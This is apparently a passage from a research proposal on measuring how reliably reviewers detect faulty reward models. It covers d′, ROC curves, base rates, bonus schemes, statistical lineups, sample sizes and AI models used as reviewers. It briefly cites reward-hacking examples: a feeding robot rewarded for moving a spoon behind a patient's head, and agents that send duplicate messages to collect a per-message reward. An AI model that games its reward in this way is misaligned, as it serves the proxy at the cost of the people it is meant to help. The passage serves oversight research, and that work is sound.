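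Confidence ratings provide more information than a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers can calculate the two rates several times, each time counting a different range of ratings as a flag. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.37, the results might look like this:

| Ratings that count as a flag | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly faulty" only | 5% | 39% |
| "Certainly" or "probably faulty" | 20% | 70% |
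| Everything except "probably" or "certainly sound" | 50% | 91% |

Plotting hit rate against false alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUROC) is about 0.83 for this reviewer. Using the curve avoids the problem with Adebayo and colleagues' ratings, where the conclusion depended on whether a 3 out of 5 counted as a flag.

A reviewer who flags every faulty model has an infinite d′, because z(1) is infinite. This will happen often if each reviewer sees only four faulty models. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty models. Four out of four then becomes 4.5/5, or 90%. The correction has a large effect with so few faulty models, so it is better to estimate d′ for the group than for each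 reviewer.

### What a flag is worth

At 10% prevalence, 20 of the 200 models are faulty. With a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, reviewers sort them as follows:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Of the 50 flags, 14 (28%) are correct. Of the 150 models that reviewers clear, 6 (4%) are faulty, compared with 10% of all models before the review. If only 1% of models were faulty, about 3% of flags would be correct with the same hit and false alarm rates. For half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7% while the hit rate stayed at 70%.

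The check may still be worth running when only a small share of flags are correct. Following up 50 flags to find 14 faulty models may be a good use of time if a developer can test each flag with a quick intervention, but may not be if each follow-up means training several policies.

These figures also depend on the definition of a fault. Suppose 30 of the 180 sound models rely on a shortcut that costs no return in the test environments, and reviewers flag 18 of them. If the researchers reclassified these 30 models as faulty after seeing the results, the same reviewer answers would give a hit rate of 64% (32 of 50) instead of 70%, and a false alarm rate of 12% (18 of 150) instead of 20%. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 28% to 64%.

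### Paying reviewers

An obvious payment scheme, a bonus for each correct verdict, would discourage people from finding faults. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common targets are and on the payoffs. In the standard formula, a reviewer who wants to maximise earnings should flag a model only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty model as from a sound one, where

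β = (share sound / share faulty) × (gain from judging a sound model correctly / gain from judging a faulty model correctly)

With equal bonuses and 10% prevalence, β is 9, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.37 would do best to flag only about 18% of faulty models and 1% of sound ones. About 91% of this reviewer's verdicts would be correct, compared with 79% for the reviewer in the table above, who finds four times as many faults. If the bonus for correctly flagging a faulty model were nine times as large, β would be 1, and the same reviewer would do best to flag about 75% of faulty models and 25% of sound ones.

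Reviewers can infer from the larger bonus that faults exist, but not what they are or which models have them. Blinded and warned reviewers should therefore get the same bonus scheme, so that the scheme can't explain a difference between the two groups.

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed how 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions paid online workers. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay and 52 mentioned bonuses, but researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. Only 12 papers discussed how payment might have affected the results. The review excluded debugging studies, so it applies only indirectly here, but its advice is sensible. They recommend that researchers state what behaviour they want to encourage, set fair base pay, design the bonus to reward that behaviour, ask participants for feedback, and consider afterwards whether the scheme worked.

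A short pilot would show how long it takes to review 40 models, so that base pay can be set at a fair hourly wage. Kaur and colleagues found only five papers that discussed how researchers explained the incentive scheme to participants. One of these papers included a question about pay in its comprehension test, which would be useful here because an unequal bonus is easy to misunderstand. Kaur and colleagues also advise caution with penalties, which can raise the stakes but may discourage people from taking part.

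### The lineup protocol

Reviewers can miss a fault because it left no visible trace or because they misjudged a trace they saw, and a study of their verdicts can't easily show which happened. The lineup protocol from statistical graphics tests visibility separately. Buja, Wickham and others introduced it in 2009, and Majumder, Hofmann and Cook later compared it with conventional statistical tests. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015) likens it to a police lineup. The researcher hides a plot of the real data among plots of data simulated without the pattern of interest, and a viewer who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

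For reward review, the researchers would hide the suspect model's picture among 19 pictures from sound models trained for the same task. If the fault is invisible, a viewer picks the suspect by chance one time in 20. The chance that at least two of five independent viewers do so is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. Two correct picks out of five would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a visible difference.

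More viewers make the test more powerful. If the fault is visible enough for each viewer to pick the suspect 40% of the time, at least two of five viewers will pick it about 66% of the time. With ten viewers and a threshold of three, this rises to 83%, and the chance of a false positive falls to about 1%.

In practice, viewers of the same lineup are not fully independent. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) reports that 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot and gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.017. If the viewers had been guessing independently, it would have been about 0.001. One likely reason for the difference is that everyone sees the same 19 comparison plots. One of these may happen to stand out and draw votes, or they may all be unremarkable and make the real plot look unusual. Using several lineups with different sound models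 would reduce this problem.

The pictures must also have the same format. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that if the real data has its own colour, the difference is built into the design and there is nothing left to test. A heatmap with a different colour range would have the same effect. Li and colleagues likewise recommend removing or standardising labels and legends.

Li and colleagues used lineups to test whether people can find faults in a simpler type of model, linear regression. Analysts check these models by plotting the residuals, the differences between the data and the model's predictions, and looking for patterns that suggest the model is wrong. The researchers showed lineups of these plots to 443 people and compared their collective verdicts with the results of numerical tests designed for each fault.

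| Planted fault | Numerical test flagged | Viewers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Curved relationship | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

With one exception, the viewers flagged only plots that the numerical test also flagged. Li and colleagues argue that this favours the viewers, because many of the faults that only the test flagged were too small to matter in practice. For reward models, severity scores could show whether the faults that only the numerical test finds matter. If they reduce return only slightly, the viewers' lower hit rate may be acceptable.

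A lineup can't replace the main study, because real reviewers rarely have 19 sound models for comparison. It also tests only whether one picture looks different from the rest, so a harmlessly shaped reward might stand out, while a fault that all 20 models share would not. For example, if all 20 had learned from the same clips of the feeding robot, they might all have learned to reward moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The researchers therefore have to confirm separately that the other 19 are sound.

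Lineups can also help researchers choose a display. As *Variations of Q-Q Plots* notes, researchers can show the same data in different designs and compare how often viewers find the real plot. They could do this with heatmaps, bar charts and line charts of the same reward models, then use the best display in the main study.

### How many models and reviewers

Finding 14 of 20 faulty models gives a hit rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 81 faulty models.

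To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of faults, a developer needs at least 59 faulty models with no misses, or 93 with one miss. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in 59 faulty models would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If 10% of the models are faulty, a test with 59 faulty models needs 590 models in total. Even reviewers with a true miss rate of 2% would get through 59 faulty models without a miss only about 30% of the time.

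These calculations treat each model as giving one independent result. When several people review the same models, their verdicts are related, because some faults are easier than others and some people are better at finding them. Radiology researchers deal with this through multi-reader, multi-case analysis, which treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. In a simple version, the uncertainty in the average hit rate is

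variance = V(reviewers)/R + V(models)/M + V(residual)/(R × M)

for R reviewers who all judge the same M faulty models. V(reviewers) measures how much people differ in ability, V(models) how much faults differ in difficulty, and V(residual) everything else. The table assumes an average hit rate of 70%, with standard deviations of 10 percentage points between reviewers and 25 between models.

| Faulty models | Reviewers | Verdicts | Margin of error if all verdicts were independent | Margin allowing for both samples |
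|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±6 points | ±14 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | ±2 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±3 points | ±8 points |

Recruiting ten times as many reviewers hardly improves precision, because the study still covers only 20 faults. Training more models helps more, even with half as many verdicts. The standard deviations are guesses, but a pilot study could estimate them. These figures probably understate the precision of comparisons between displays, because every group judges the same models and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

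Li and colleagues describe a related method from earlier lineup research, a logistic regression that treats participants as a random sample. A study of reward review should also treat the models as a random sample. Otherwise, its results would apply only to the faults the researchers planted.

The data would also show whether adding a second reviewer, as in double reading of scans, is worthwhile. Two reviewers who each find 70% of faults would together find 91% if their misses were independent. If instead 20% of faults are invisible to everyone and each reviewer finds 87.5% of the rest, each still finds 70% alone, but together they find only 79%. If both miss exactly the same 30%, the second reviewer adds no hits. False alarms may still rise to 36%, in which case d′ falls from 1.37 for one reviewer to 0.88 for the pair, making two reviewers worse than one. Because several people review every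 model, researchers can directly measure how often reviewers miss the same faults.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models that can read images could serve in the study either as stand-ins for people, to compare displays cheaply, or as reviewers that a developer might use. Each use requires different evidence.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 AI models as stand-ins for human participants. It adapted five earlier studies in which people had used different types of explanation, then checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results. The average rank correlation was 0.65, and the best model reached 0.88. However, three of the five studies compared only three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would get a positive correlation half the time. In the study closest to fault-finding, where health professionals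 used explanations to improve a classifier, only five of the 14 models showed agreement clearly above zero.

Kenny and colleagues check whether an AI model ranks conditions in the same order as people do, not whether it matches their scores, because a model can get every score wrong and still rank the conditions correctly. Suppose people find 60% of faults with a picture and 45% without one, while an AI model finds 90% and 85%. The model's scores are 30 and 40 points too high, but the order is still right because those errors differ by only 10 points, less than the 15-point gap between the human scores. AI stand-ins could therefore help researchers choose which displays to test on people, but they can't provide a human detection rate. Kenny and colleagues say their method should complement user testing, not replace it. Their experiments give little evidence about reading pictures, because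 they supplied attribution scores as text.

An AI model used as a reviewer in its own right doesn't have to behave like a person. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) had AI models score attribution maps by how well the visible part of the image matched the classifier's answer. On 200 images, two older models' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.50 and 0.54. The correlation between the human scorers was 0.71.

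They also trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some on data in which the cat photographs had a red dot in the corner. For each classifier, they counted how many of 20 images had a wrong answer or a poor map score. The correlation between this count and whether the classifier had trained on the dots had an absolute value of 0.70. If about half the classifiers had trained on the dots, this would correspond to a d′ of roughly 2, better than in the worked example above. But a red dot in a corner is easy to see, and the researchers didn't report hit or false alarm rates.

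A specialised network may be enough to check some pictures. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) trained one on simulated residual plots, and it was more sensitive than human viewers but less sensitive than the conventional tests. A similar network for reward heatmaps could learn from the study's own sound and faulty models, though it might miss types of fault absent from its training data. Software can also look for spurious features without a picture. In *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), an automatic method matched or outperformed human supervision, which, according to the paper, is expensive and tends to produce false positives.

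*Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that general AI models made larger errors than people on most basic chart-reading tasks, such as judging areas, although a specially trained model did very well on curvature. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that eight models did worse than people on average and made different errors. AI has improved a lot since then, so the average scores are probably out of date. If the errors still differ, an AI model could be a better second reviewer than another person, because it would be less likely to miss the same problems as the first reviewer.

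The proposed study would give AI models the same pictures and instructions as people and ask them for the same kinds of verdicts and ratings. The control without a picture is even more important for models than for people. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025) asked models questions about charts with the charts removed, to test whether they were relying on prior knowledge. A model's training data might include the dashboard light or CoastRunners, so the proposed study should use new faults with neutral names.

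Kenny and colleagues suggest about 100 evaluations per model as a starting point. In their data, samples of this size reproduced about 93% of the comparisons found with the full set. But 100 answers from one AI model don't reproduce the differences between 100 human reviewers, so the analysis should treat them as repeated readings by a single reviewer and report results for each AI model separately.

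### Planted and natural faults

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. This concern applies here too, especially since researchers tend to plant faults they can describe in a sentence. But planted faults could also be harder to find, because reviewers have some idea of what usually goes wrong and may not think to look for something artificial. Since the bias could go either way, the study should measure it.

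In simulated environments, researchers can train many reward models on ordinary, limited preference data without planting any faults, then train a policy on each. Some policies will lose much more true return than others, and the reward models behind those policies have natural faults, even if nobody yet knows what the faults are. The fault in the reward model for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot is of this type, because nobody planted it. Detecting a difference between a 70% hit rate for planted faults and a 50% rate for natural faults of similar severity would take about 90 independent verdicts on each type of fault.

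The researchers still have to trace each natural fault to the reward model before they include it. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that received a reward of 0.02 for each message during part of a game. They learned to send duplicate messages, which the reward explains, but they also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A reviewer could reasonably flag the message reward. But no picture of the reward function would show a reward for diary entries, so it would be unfair to count the duplicate entries as a fault the reviewer missed.

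Reward models that score a chatbot's answers have no known true reward function to measure losses against. Researchers could instead use faults that developers discovered after release, and show reviewers visual summaries of the version that had them. These faults would have arisen naturally, but the sample would exclude any that developers haven't discovered, so the measured hit rate would probably be too high.
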